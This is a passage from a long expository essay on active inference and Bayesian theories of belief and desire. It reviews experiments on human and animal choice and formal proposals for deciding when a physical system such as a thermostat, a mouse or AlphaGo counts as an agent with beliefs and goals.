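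In 2022 Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer also argued that models based on expected free energy contain both beliefs and desires, because some of their terms play the role that everyday psychology gives to desire. Wilson and colleagues now say that active inference explicitly preserves the distinction between the two, because an agent can believe it is in one state while preferring an observation it has not yet had. Friston co-wrote both Wilson's paper and *Controlled optimism*.

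Other writers on active inference still describe preferences as beliefs. Junker and colleagues quote a 2022 textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston that treats an agent's preference for a course of action as a belief about what it expects to do. They reply that "belief" in these papers just means a probability distribution, whose direction of fit depends on how the agent uses it.

In agents that plan, preferences seem to have the format of beliefs but the function of desires. The claim that desires are beliefs is more plausible for reflexes, where a single prediction about the arm performs much of the function of both. *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain* also points out that scientists could revise their concepts of "belief" and "desire" without changing how people use the words in everyday conversation.

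### Wishful thinking and self-deception

If expecting and wanting share a mechanism, people should sometimes confuse the two. Filan asks why a man who predicts that he will see his hand holding a cup doesn't just look at a picture of his hand holding one. Kulveit answers that convincing pictures of this kind are rare, and that people fall for good illusions. In the rubber hand experiments, an experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and the subject's hidden hand at the same time, and the subject begins to treat the rubber hand as his own. Kulveit thinks the theory predicts some wishful thinking by default. For example, someone who hopes to see a friend may more easily mistake a stranger's face for the friend's.

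That prediction follows more clearly from the earlier models than from the later ones. In the earlier models a preference can distort perception, as it did for Buckley and colleagues' simulated agent. An agent that keeps its preferences separate from its beliefs and infers the present state exactly would not have this bias. Wishful thinking would therefore be some evidence against a complete separation of belief and desire. But a brain that used one state for both might be far too optimistic. For example, a hungry man who firmly predicted a full stomach could come to believe that he had eaten.

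Perhaps goals and firm beliefs lie on a continuum, depending on how much the agent relies on action to keep the belief true. For example, a student who believes that he is successful could apply to a prestigious university, where an acceptance would support the belief and a rejection would count against it. Instead, he decides that its courses aren't very interesting and applies somewhere easier. His belief resembles a goal because he can support it through achievement, but he can also protect it by changing his other beliefs.

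His belief alone gives him no reason to avoid applying. Suppose his credence that he is successful is 0.9, and that the university would accept him with probability 0.6 if he is and 0.2 if he isn't. An acceptance would raise his credence to 0.96 and a rejection would lower it to 0.82. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 0.9, so he can't expect to lose confidence by applying. A rejection would lower a firmer belief even less, for example from 0.99 to 0.98.

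To explain why he doesn't apply, we need to add that he would mind a rejection more than he would enjoy an acceptance. If his log preferences are 1 for an acceptance, −3 for a rejection and 0 for no letter, applying has an expected value of 0.56 × 1 + 0.44 × (−3) = −0.76. The information he would gain adds only 0.03 nats, so he doesn't apply. This is ordinary fear, and we can't explain it by replacing the preference with a firm belief.

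A firm belief helps explain why he changes his mind about the courses. Suppose his credence that he is successful is 0.99, and his credence that the courses are interesting is 0.8. He thinks that a successful person applies to interesting courses nine times in ten, and that if the person isn't successful or the courses aren't interesting, the chance of applying is one in ten. He then notices that he hasn't applied. By Bayes' rule, his credence in his success falls only to 0.97, but his credence that the courses are interesting falls to 0.32. If his credence in his success had started at 0.5, the same observation would have reduced it to 0.22, and his credence that the courses are interesting would have fallen only to 0.69.

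The student has followed Bayes' rule, but his model leaves out fear, the real reason he didn't apply. Like Ortega and colleagues' agent with the two boxes, he has treated his own action as evidence of something that didn't cause it. So far this is an honest mistake made with a poor model. It is self-deception only if he also has a motive for leaving the fear out, and the firmness of his belief doesn't provide one.

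The theory also fits the other things he might have done. If he had applied, we could say he was acting to make his belief true, and if he had lost confidence, we could say his prior was weak. The theory therefore permits self-deception but doesn't explain it, unless we can measure his priors and preferences independently of what he does. One could test the explanation by having the university admit students by lottery. A rejection would then be no evidence about his success, so if he had dismissed the courses to protect that belief, he should be less inclined to dismiss them.

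## Do people and animals act as these theories say?

Active inference and expected utility theory often predict the same behaviour, as they can in the T-maze. To find out which theory describes people better, experimenters need choices for which the two predictions differ.

### Snacks and colours

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, asked 20 hungry students to make 300 choices each between two lotteries. Each lottery contained one to four different snacks, none of which the student strongly liked or disliked. At the end, the researchers picked one of the student's choices at random and gave the student one snack from the chosen lottery, with every snack in it equally likely. In half of the trials, the two lotteries had similar expected utilities but different numbers of snacks.

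Expected utility theory predicts a nearly random choice in those trials. The active inference model scores a lottery by the KL divergence from the predicted outcomes to the preferred ones, so it favours lotteries with high entropy as well as high utility. A lottery over four equally likely snacks has an entropy of ln 4 = 1.39 nats, and a lottery with only one snack has zero entropy. Precision here multiplies the scores before the softmax, so choices become less random as it rises. At a precision of 1, the model predicts that a student who likes all the snacks equally will choose the four-snack lottery with probability 0.8. If the students had shown no preference for variety, the result would have counted against this model.

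After the researchers allowed for expected utility and risk, 16 of the 20 students leaned towards the more varied lottery. This effect was statistically significant in 14 of them, while three other students significantly avoided variety. In trials where the active inference model clearly predicted one choice and the utility model did not, the students made that choice 75% of the time.

The 75% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had already fitted both models to the same choices. The overall comparison also depended on how they treated precision. When they estimated it separately for each student, active inference scored better for 15 of the 20, although one student accounted for about two thirds of the difference in the total scores. A statistical method less sensitive to outliers still strongly favoured active inference. But when they assigned every student the same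 precision, the utility model's total was slightly better.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe the students as keeping their options open, but the snack was drawn at random, so the students may just have liked variety. The researchers grant that a utility theorist could add a bonus for entropy, but argue that active inference requires one. Whether it does depends on the choice of hidden states, as with the arms of the T-maze. If the state is the chosen lottery and the snack is a random observation, the full expected free energy includes an ambiguity of 1.39 nats, which exactly cancels the entropy, so the model would predict no taste for variety.

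In a second experiment, 19 people chose between sets of one to four colours and then saw a square in one of the colours they had chosen. They again tended to prefer the larger sets. This makes it less likely that the first result was specific to food, but a liking for variety would explain it too.

### Information that can't be used

The theories also disagree about useless information, such as the signal about lamps in another room. Animals seem to want it. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments in which an animal chooses between two options, then waits for its reward. One option comes with a signal that reveals the reward early but doesn't change it. Pigeons preferred the option with the signal even when it gave two pellets on average and the other always gave three. Researchers have found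 similar behaviour in starlings, rats, monkeys and people.

An agent that cared only about pellets would take three pellets over two. An active inference agent might take the two, because it adds the value of information to that of reward. But the animals may have enjoyed anticipating the reward rather than valued the information itself, and Schwartenbeck and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about this.

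Because the model adds the two values, it predicts that an animal will want the signal equally whether the reward is large or small. In one experiment, monkeys wanted the signal more when the possible water reward was larger. The researchers matched this result by letting precision rise with the size of the reward, from 0.5 to 2 in their simulation. If the signal is worth 0.693 nats, that change raises the probability of choosing it from 0.59 to 0.80. Animals may choose more precisely when rewards are larger, but the original prediction was wrong, and the researchers adjusted the model after seeing the data.

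Their simulations produced another testable prediction. An agent that wants to learn the odds of a risky option should choose it often at first and less often once it knows them. An agent that explores at random should show no early preference for the risky option.

If people do explore in this way, they may be following simpler rules rather than computing expected information gain. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) studied people who were free to choose among several learning activities, and reported evidence for rules such as choosing based on one's percentage of correct answers or recent improvement. These rules take little computation and still keep people away from activities they can't learn.

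### Fitting rival models to the same choices

Researchers can also fit several models to the same people's data and compare the models. In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), 25 people collected apples in an imaginary forest over 120 trials. The safe path always gave six apples. The risky path gave between none and twelve, with an average of 9.6 in a good context and 2.4 in a bad one. The context changed at random, and participants could give a ranger one apple to learn which it was.

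An active inference model with five free parameters scored better on the Bayesian information criterion than two basic reinforcement learning models, which had two and three. The criterion rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

Participants usually asked the ranger, which the researchers regard as a sign of exploration. But the ranger, like the cue in the T-maze, is also useful to someone who knows the odds and cares only about the reward. Without the ranger, each path gives six apples on average. Someone who asks the ranger can take the risky path in the good context and the safe path in the bad one, for an average of 0.5 × 9.6 + 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 6.8 apples.

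The participants' early choices are better evidence of curiosity. In the bad context they tried the risky path at first and then mostly gave it up. A reinforcement learning agent with a bonus for unfamiliar options might do the same, but neither of the rival models included such a bonus. The active inference model did not reproduce the participants' occasional returns to the risky path late in the experiment. Zhang and colleagues suggest these returns might be due to forgetting.

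Electrodes on the scalp recorded the participants' brain activity. When people chose a path, activity in the middle frontal gyrus correlated with both expected free energy and expected reward. Since reward is one component of expected free energy, these correlations don't show whether the brain computes all of expected free energy.

Studies in this area often don't test their models against strong alternatives. *Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem* compares its model of human choices with four others, but three of them are the same model with its inference mechanism switched off. Such a comparison can show that the mechanism helps, but not that a different theory would do worse. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* leaves comparing models of repeated games between people to future research.

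Marković, Stojić and colleagues (2021), in *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits*, used stronger rivals, but tested them only in simulation. They compared active inference with two leading algorithms for choosing among slot machine arms. All three learned in the same way and differed only in how they chose. The active inference agent picked the arm with the highest value of

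2λμ + 1/(2ν)

Here μ is the arm's estimated chance of paying out, λ is the strength of the agent's preference for payouts, and ν is the number of times it has tried the arm, plus two for its prior.

When the odds stayed the same, active inference did better at first but eventually fell behind, after about 10,000 pulls in the problems with ten arms. This is because the formula can keep the agent on a worse arm. Suppose λ is 0.1, as in these simulations, and the agent has learned from many pulls that one arm pays out half the time. That arm scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The best arm pays out 60% of the time, but by bad luck it has paid out only three times in its first 12 pulls. Its estimated chance is 4/14, so it scores 0.057 + 0.036 = 0.093. The agent therefore chooses the worse arm, and it may never return to the best one, because the bonus for an arm doesn't grow while the arm is neglected.

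When the best arm changed from time to time, active inference usually did better than both rivals, though its advantage shrank as the changes became more frequent. The researchers had chosen λ for these tests by comparing the agent's performance at different values, which may have helped it. Marković and colleagues think the results make active inference more credible as an account of human and animal behaviour. But people could cope well with changing odds by some other method. A more distinctive prediction is that when the odds stay the same, people will sometimes settle permanently on a mediocre option.

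### Computational phenotyping

If a model fits people reasonably well, researchers can use it to measure how individuals differ, an approach called computational phenotyping. They build a model of a task, find the parameter values that best explain each person's responses, and interpret differences in those values as differences in people's priors, precision or rates of learning. *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* (Schwartenbeck and Friston, 2016) gives a worked example.

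Suppose one option is better than another by 1 nat. A person with a precision of 1 will choose it 73% of the time, and a person with a precision of 3 will choose it 95% of the time. But the second person might instead have a precision of 1 and a preference three times as strong, which would produce the same choices. An experimenter can separate these explanations only if the task lets people seek information. A stronger preference for winning would make the person explore less, whereas a higher precision would make all her choices less random.

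Smith, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Slower Learning Rates from Negative Outcomes in Substance Use Disorder*, applied an active inference model to a game with three buttons, each with its own unknown chance of winning. Participants played 20 games of 16 turns. In an earlier study, the group had compared 147 people seeking treatment for substance use disorders with 54 healthy people, and found that the substance users learned more slowly from losses and more quickly from wins, and that their choices were less precise.

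In this model, each win or loss adds the person's learning rate to a running count of wins or losses. If someone starts with a count of one win and one loss for a button and then loses three times, a learning rate of 0.5 reduces the estimated chance of winning to 1 / 3.5 = 0.29. A learning rate of 0.2 reduces it only to 1 / 2.6 = 0.38, so the person is more likely to keep pressing a bad button. Smith and colleagues suggest that something similar may help explain why people continue to use drugs despite the harm.

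A year later, 83 of the substance users and 48 of the healthy participants played again, and the groups still differed in their learning rates. Individuals' parameters were less stable, with intraclass correlations between 0.25 and 0.54, where 1 would mean that everyone had the same value both times. The model is therefore more reliable for describing groups than it would be for diagnosing a patient.

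The study doesn't show that the participants were minimising expected free energy. A reinforcement learning model with separate learning rates for wins and losses might also show the same difference. The estimates also depend on what else is in the model. *Computational Mechanisms of Learning and Forgetting Differentiate Affective and Substance Use Disorders* uses an active inference model that also includes forgetting and pessimism. In a model without forgetting, someone who forgets old results could look like someone who learns quickly from new ones.

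### Neurons that played Pong

Friston's free energy principle is supposed to apply to neurons as well as people. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this with mouse and human neurons growing on a grid of electrodes. Electrical pulses told the culture where the ball was in a simplified version of the video game Pong, and the culture's activity moved the paddle. The culture received a short, predictable burst of stimulation after a hit and four seconds of unpredictable stimulation after a miss.

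The researchers gave the neurons no conventional reward. They reasoned that if neurons act to make their inputs more predictable, the cultures should learn to hit the ball. They compared the first five minutes of play with the last 15 over 399 sessions. Nine mouse cultures provided 101 of the sessions and 11 human cultures provided 138. The rest were controls, including electrodes without cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, and a paddle driven by random noise. Only the cultures that played with information about the ball improved, and by the end their rallies were longer than those of all the controls.

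The prediction would have failed if the neurons had not improved. But the two kinds of feedback differed in length and frequency as well as predictability, so the neurons may have responded to something other than predictability. The burst after a hit might have strengthened the connections that had just been active. Kagan and colleagues also tried replacing the feedback with silence, and giving no feedback at all, and concluded that structured feedback was important for learning. The human cultures started out worse than the cell-free controls, which the researchers suggest could be due to either poor control or exploration.

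The word "sentience" in the title caused a dispute. Kagan and colleagues define it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. By that definition, a thermostat that learns a household's routine would arguably be sentient. Most people use the word to mean the capacity to feel, which the experiment didn't test. In 2023 Fuat Balcı and colleagues objected to both "intelligence" and "sentience" in a reply, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*. The choice of word matters morally because many people think we owe consideration to anything that can feel. *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of the experiment, has "silicon sentience" in its subtitle.

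*Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, 2023) tested perception instead of action. The researchers stimulated cultures of rat neurons with mixtures of signals from two hidden sources. Gradually, some neurons came to respond mainly to one source and some to the other, and the estimated changes in their connections reduced variational free energy. Drugs that made the network more or less excitable disrupted this process, and the researchers interpreted their effect as a change in the network's priors.

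*Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a review, attributes an earlier version of this result to Hebbian plasticity, in which neurons that are active together strengthen their connections. The two explanations are compatible, since Hebbian changes could be how a culture reduces free energy. A fall in free energy is therefore weak evidence against the view that the Hebbian rule alone explains the result. The evidence would be stronger if the free energy model correctly predicted changes that the simpler rule got wrong.

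### Reading other people's goals

People also have to explain each other's behaviour, and here a Bayesian theory has done well. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that an observer imagines how a roughly rational agent would pursue each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) P(goal | environment)

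Suppose a woman is in a corridor with a kitchen at the left end and an office at the right end. Each step lowers her reward by 1, and she chooses by softmax with a precision of 1. She then steps towards her goal with probability 0.88. If the two goals are equally likely at first, one step to the left raises the probability that her goal is the kitchen to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.98.

If she then steps to the right, an observer who assumes that her goal is fixed should still assign a probability of 0.88 to the kitchen being her goal. Most of us would think she had changed her mind. If the observer allows a probability of 0.25 that she switches goals between steps, the probability that her goal is the kitchen after the same three steps is 0.26.

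Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed people animations of an agent moving through simple mazes and asked them to rate its possible goals. In this first experiment, a model in which the agent's goal could change fitted best, and its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the average ratings. To distinguish this model from a simpler rule that used only the agent's latest movement, they ran a second experiment in which they asked people what the agent's goal had been at an earlier moment. The model with changeable goals matched people's answers better than the simpler rule.

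This is good evidence of how people interpret behaviour in simple mazes, but not evidence that the people they watch plan in this way, since observers could all share the same mistaken theory.

### What could count against active inference?

Zhang and colleagues note that, for any behaviour, some choice of priors will make it look like ideal Bayesian decision-making, and they count this as a strength. A related theorem shows that every deterministic behaviour can be described in terms of beliefs and goals. This flexibility is also the main difficulty in testing these theories, because a theory that can fit any result gains no support from fitting one.

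Specific models are less flexible. *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025) fitted three active inference models to simulated choices. None fitted well when the choices came from agents that used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. People's choices could therefore show that a model with a fixed structure fails.

Defenders of active inference usually reply, as Seth and colleagues did over the dark room, that the principle is a framework and only the models built from it can be tested. Goldwyn, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study*, similarly describe active inference as a set of axioms for building models. On this view, the monkeys' behaviour refuted one model of curiosity but not the principle.

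This reply is reasonable, but it has to apply to successes as well. If the monkeys' behaviour is evidence only against one model, then the students' preference for variety is evidence only for another. A successful prediction supports active inference in general only if active inference required it and its rivals did not. The preference for variety doesn't meet that condition, because some versions of active inference don't predict it and utility theorists can add it to their own models.

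Researchers would have stronger evidence if they fixed their models' priors in advance. They could estimate a person's preferences and precision in one task, use the same values to predict her choices in another, and compare the predictions with those of a rival model that had the same number of free parameters. The modest stability that Smith and colleagues found over a year suggests that such predictions would be rough for individuals.

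Goldwyn and colleagues have built models that could be tested this way. They simulated two people estimating the average of two bars in a chart. One judges quickly and is biased by the marks on the axis, while the other works slowly and tends to forget the first bar. The two make different errors and move their eyes differently, but the researchers have not yet fitted either model to data from real people.

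## When can a physical system be said to have beliefs and goals?

Researchers who study how students choose snacks can assume that students have beliefs and goals, but they can't assume this of a dish of neurons, a thermostat or a falling stone. The usual starting point for such cases is Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer predicts what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Dennett contrasted this with predicting from the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics (the physical stance) or from what it is designed to do (the design stance).

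For Dennett, the right stance is the most useful one. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares a falling stone with the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo. Newton's laws directly predict the stone's parabolic path, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the shape of that path unexplained. The policy network only reacts to the position on the board, but "it wants to win at Go" is a short description that predicts a good deal of what it does. A mechanical description would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

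However, whether it is useful to attribute beliefs and goals to a system depends on the observer. Someone with unlimited computing power could predict AlphaGo's moves from the list of numbers without mentioning winning. An observer who knows how a system works inside can instead check whether its internal states behave as beliefs should.

### Interpretation maps

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) considers a machine that receives inputs and moves from one internal state to another. An interpretation map assigns each internal state y a belief ψ(h | y), a probability distribution over the hidden states h of some outside world. The interpretation also includes a model of that world, κ(h′, s | h), the probability that the world moves from h to h′ and produces the input s.

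The beliefs have to change as Bayes' rule requires. If the input s can take the machine from state y to state y′, then

ψ(h′ | y′) = Σ κ(h′, s | h) ψ(h | y) / p(s | y)

The sum is over h, and p(s | y) is the total probability of the input under the belief y represents. So the next state must represent the posterior. If the belief gives an input zero probability, the rule doesn't restrict what the machine does when it receives that input.

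One of Virgo and colleagues' examples is a machine that receives the results of a series of coin tosses and stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. Suppose we interpret it as trying to find out which of two coins someone is tossing, one that lands heads 75% of the time or one that does so 25% of the time. If the stored number is d, the machine's probability for the first coin is 3^d / (1 + 3^d). This is 0.5 at the start, 0.75 after one head and 0.9 after two. Bayes' rule gives the same answers. For example, a second head should raise 0.75 to (0.75 × 0.75) / (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.9.

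The same machine has other interpretations. If the two coins land heads 60% and 40% of the time, a stored number of 2 stands for a probability of 0.69 instead of 0.9, and the beliefs are again consistent. Nothing inside the machine determines which interpretation is correct, although Virgo and colleagues allow that something outside it could, such as its designer's intentions.

Some interpretations fail. Suppose a simpler machine remembers only the last toss, and we interpret its "heads" state as a probability of 0.75 for the first coin. A second head should raise this to 0.9, but the machine stays in the same state. The interpretation works if we change the model so that someone picks a fresh coin at random before every toss. The probability that the latest coin is the first kind is then 0.75 after every head, whatever the earlier tosses were.

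If a machine can jump from any state to any other, whatever its input, it can only be interpreted as having a single belief that never changes. Every state it can reach after an input has to stand for the same posterior, and it can reach all of its states, so it never learns anything. Every machine has at least one trivial interpretation of this kind, in which its model contains nothing to learn about.

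### Beliefs that are consistent but false

The definition doesn't mention the machine's real surroundings. If a clock produces inputs that strictly alternate between heads and tails, the coin-counting machine will keep moving between probabilities of 0.5 and 0.75 for a coin that doesn't exist. Its beliefs are wrong and its model can't represent the pattern, but each belief still follows from the last by Bayes' rule.

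In most work on the free energy principle, by contrast, the model comes from the actual dynamics of the system's environment, so, as Biehl and Virgo point out, it cannot differ from those dynamics. They regard this as a special case. The more general definition, which allows the model to be wrong, seems better suited to studying deception, because a deceived person may reason correctly from a false model.

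### Adding a goal

A machine that only updates beliefs is a reasoner but not an agent. To get an agent, Biehl and Virgo add a POMDP, with its actions and rewards, and require the machine's output in each state to be the optimal action for the belief that the state stands for:

ω(m) = π*(ψ(m))

Here m is the machine's state, ω(m) is its output, ψ(m) is the belief and π* is the POMDP's optimal policy. Under this definition, an agent is a machine together with a POMDP that it can be interpreted as solving. The same machine with a different POMDP is therefore, strictly speaking, a different agent. The machine never observes the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation.

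They show that such machines exist using a problem that Edward Sondik published in 1978, which has two hidden states, two actions and two possible inputs. The machine's state is a number from 0 to 1 that stands for the probability of the first hidden state. The machine takes action 1 if this number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise.

Suppose the machine is in state 0.5, takes action 2 and then receives input 1. Under action 2, the world ends up in the first hidden state with probability 0.5 if it was already there and 0.4 if it wasn't, so the machine should predict the first hidden state with probability 0.45. Input 1 has a probability of 0.9 in the first hidden state and 0.4 in the second. Bayes' rule therefore gives

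(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.405 / 0.625 = 0.648

The machine's own rule for this case contains no probabilities of hidden states or inputs. It replaces m with 9/5 − 72 / (5m + 60), which for m = 0.5 is 1.8 − 1.152 = 0.648. If it had received input 2 instead, it would have moved to 0.12, just above the threshold, and a second input 2 would have taken it to about 0.105, where it switches to action 1. (Biehl and Virgo list the payoffs as rewards, but the machine's choices seem to be optimal only if they are costs. When the first hidden state is certain, action 1 has a payoff of 4 and action 2 a payoff of zero, yet the machine takes action 2.)

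A system can therefore meet the definition without computing any probabilities. Even the lookup-table copy of the office robot meets it, if the original acted optimally, because each history the copy keeps track of can stand for the belief a Bayesian would hold after that history. Realists about the mind would probably take this as a sign that the definition is too broad. But the definition also requires exact Bayesian updating and optimal action, so a brain that only approximates the posterior would not qualify. Biehl and Virgo present the definition as an example of what a precise answer could look like, not as a realistic description of living things.

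### Goals without a view inside

An observer can often see only a system's inputs and outputs. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, Virgo and timorl (a pseudonym) assume that the observer knows how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs, but nothing about its internal states. They then ask which goals and beliefs would make that behaviour optimal.

A teleo-environment represents a system's goals and beliefs together. It is an imagined environment that receives the system's actions and sends back inputs. On each step it also produces a signal, which the system can't see, for success or lack of success. The system's behaviour is optimal if no other policy would have a higher probability of succeeding at least once.

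This definition of success affects how the attributed beliefs should change. Suppose the system succeeds on the first step with probability 0.9 and enters environment X, and otherwise doesn't succeed and enters environment Y. It can't tell X from Y. On the second step, action A succeeds in X and action B succeeds in Y.

To make sure of at least one success, the system should act as if it were in Y, even though an onlooker who followed Bayes' rule would give X a probability of 0.9. A system that acted on the onlooker's belief would choose A, but if it is in X, it has already succeeded and has nothing more to gain. If the right action always works, choosing B therefore guarantees at least one success, while choosing A gives only a 0.9 probability of one. Similarly, someone who has emailed a friend and wants to be sure she gets at least one message should plan the next attempt for the case in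 which the email never arrived.

The observer can thus attribute beliefs that change by Bayes' rule, as long as each update conditions on lack of success as well as on what the system has seen and done. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* calls this value-laden filtering. Alternatively, the observer can change the goal so that the system can succeed only once. Ordinary Bayesian updating then works, because the system can believe that it is probably in X and have no reason to care what it does there. No behaviour could show whether the system has an odd belief and a simple goal, as in the first interpretation, or an ordinary belief and a more complicated goal, as in the second.

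### Every deterministic system has a goal

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* proves that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment. We can construct one by imagining an environment in which the system can succeed, but any departure from its actual behaviour permanently rules out success. For example, a stone's behaviour is uniquely optimal if the stone "believes" that it will fail unless it falls exactly as stones fall.

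The converse also holds, so a policy that involves chance is never uniquely optimal. Such a policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and its probability of success is the average of theirs. If the mixture is optimal, each policy in it must also be optimal. A policy that involves chance can still be optimal alongside others, for instance in an environment where the system's actions make no difference.

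A random policy can, however, be uniquely optimal if we compare the system only with others that have the same limitations. Suppose a driver needs the second exit from a motorway, but the exits look alike and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never turns off, he misses both. If he turns off with probability 0.5 at each exit, he takes the second with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and every other policy without memory does worse. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* makes this argument using a version of the problem called the absent-minded driver.

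The theorem implies that we can't recognise agents by testing whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal, because every deterministic system would pass, and so would many random ones. More observation wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the system would do in every possible case.

Some attributions of goals are more useful than others. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* acknowledges that explaining a real agent by a belief that it must do exactly what it does would rarely if ever be fruitful. We would have to know the agent's whole policy already to use that explanation, so it would predict nothing new. But the framework has no way to rank attributions. A useful test therefore has to add either a reason to prefer some explanations or information about what would happen if the world were different.

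### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues add a preference for simpler explanations. They compare the hypothesis that a system is an agent, which acts roughly optimally for some goal, with the hypothesis that it is a device, which maps inputs to outputs by some fixed or random rule. If both hypotheses start with a probability of 0.5, then by Bayes' rule

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the average probability that the possible agents would give to the observed behaviour, and D is the same average for the possible devices. The averages give more weight to some goals and rules than to others, and in the general version of the theory the weight falls as the description gets longer. This is the inverse planning of Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum with an added possibility, that the system has no goal at all.

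In the experiment, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, following paths the experimenters chose. An agent could have any of four goals, one for each balloon. A device's next move depended on its last move and what was in front of it, which allows about 10^14 deterministic rules.

When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the path had a negative log probability of 11.31 under the agent hypothesis and 18.16 under the device hypothesis, a difference of 6.85, or odds of about 940 to 1 for an agent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was still judged an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by following a simple rule. A triangle that ran in circles was judged a device, with a difference of 19.5 in favour of that hypothesis. One that moved at random was judged a device with probability 0.92, although neither hypothesis explained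 its path well.

Another triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. If the agent's goal could change, the agent hypothesis scored 30.3 and the device hypothesis 64.5 (lower is better), so the triangle was almost certainly an agent. If the goal had to stay fixed, the agent hypothesis's score rose to 92.1, and the device hypothesis was the better explanation.

The result depends just as much on the list of goals. The test classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device, and Orseau and colleagues say that the behaviour seems to lose its agency once we describe it with a simple rule. But the agent hypothesis included only the four balloons as goals. If it had also included "stay close to the wall", the test might have classified the triangle as an agent. The specification theorem implies that some goal will always fit a deterministic path, so the test depends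 on having good reasons to exclude goals or give them little weight.

Orseau and colleagues suggest a more general weighting, in which a device's prior probability halves with each extra bit in its shortest program. But a device's program could contain a planner and a goal, making the device behave just like an agent. The planner adds only a fixed number of bits, so however long we watch, the agent hypothesis can never be more than a fixed number of times as probable as the device hypothesis.

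Orseau and colleagues therefore consider a prior that also penalises devices for the time they take to compute. But this prior doesn't penalise the agent hypothesis for the time spent planning, so now everything may look like an agent. They propose to compensate by, for example, penalising goals for twice their length. These adjustments are reasonable, but they show how much the answer depends on the observer's assumptions. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition of agency relative.

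### Would it act differently if the world were different?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to this approach. If a system makes only a single yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is already as short as any description of it, so we can't use simplicity to judge whether it has a goal. And a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, so the method might count it as an agent. The second objection seems weaker, because the rock can also be described very briefly as a device that stays where it is.

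*Discovering Agents* defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm would change its prices if it learnt that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas a rock in a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate the definition with a mouse on the middle square of three. The mouse tries to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 the mouse slides the opposite way. A piece of cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3.

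An experimenter now moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse that wants cheese will switch to going left. It should also switch if the cheese stays where it was but the floor becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the opposite way from the one it chose. If it switches, its choice depends on the consequences of that choice.

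Further experiments can separate what the mouse wants from what it uses as a means. Suppose the experimenter makes the cheese equally likely to turn up whichever square the mouse is on. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues give algorithms that use such experiments to find the decisions and goals in a system, and prove that the results are correct under five assumptions. One is that agents always respond optimally to the experimenter's changes. When a human and a robot share a goal, which breaks one of the assumptions, the algorithms wrongly treat them as a single agent.

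A mouse that always went right would still be uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment, because the observer can choose the goal and the imagined environment together. In the causal test, the experimenter changes the world and checks whether the same goal still explains the mouse's behaviour. This much stronger requirement allows the test to avoid the specification theorem.

It also makes the test harder to carry out. A mouse that hasn't noticed the cheese has moved will keep going right, and so will a mouse with no interest in cheese. To tell them apart, the experimenter must know what the mouse has had a chance to learn. People are easy to inform because we can talk to them, but it is less obvious how to inform an ant colony or a company. An agent may therefore fail the test only because it doesn't know what has changed.

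### The case of the thermostat

Some writers count even simple feedback systems as agents, such as a thermostat that turns the heating on if its last reading was below 20 degrees and off otherwise. Others insist that such systems only behave as if they were agents.

Biehl and Virgo's definition easily includes a thermostat. Let the hidden state be whether the room is cold or warm, and suppose that the thermometer is perfectly accurate in the model. A low reading then represents certainty that the room is cold, and a high reading represents certainty that it is warm. If the reward is 1 for heating a cold room or leaving a warm one alone, and 0 otherwise, the thermostat acts optimally because it earns the highest possible reward on every step. We could also interpret the thermostat as believing that a tank is low on water and wanting to fill it. Both interpretations would remain consistent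 if someone moved the thermostat to a refrigerator.

The thermostat also has a teleo-environment for which it is uniquely optimal, because it is deterministic. But the same is true of a brick and of a broken thermostat that always gives the same output.

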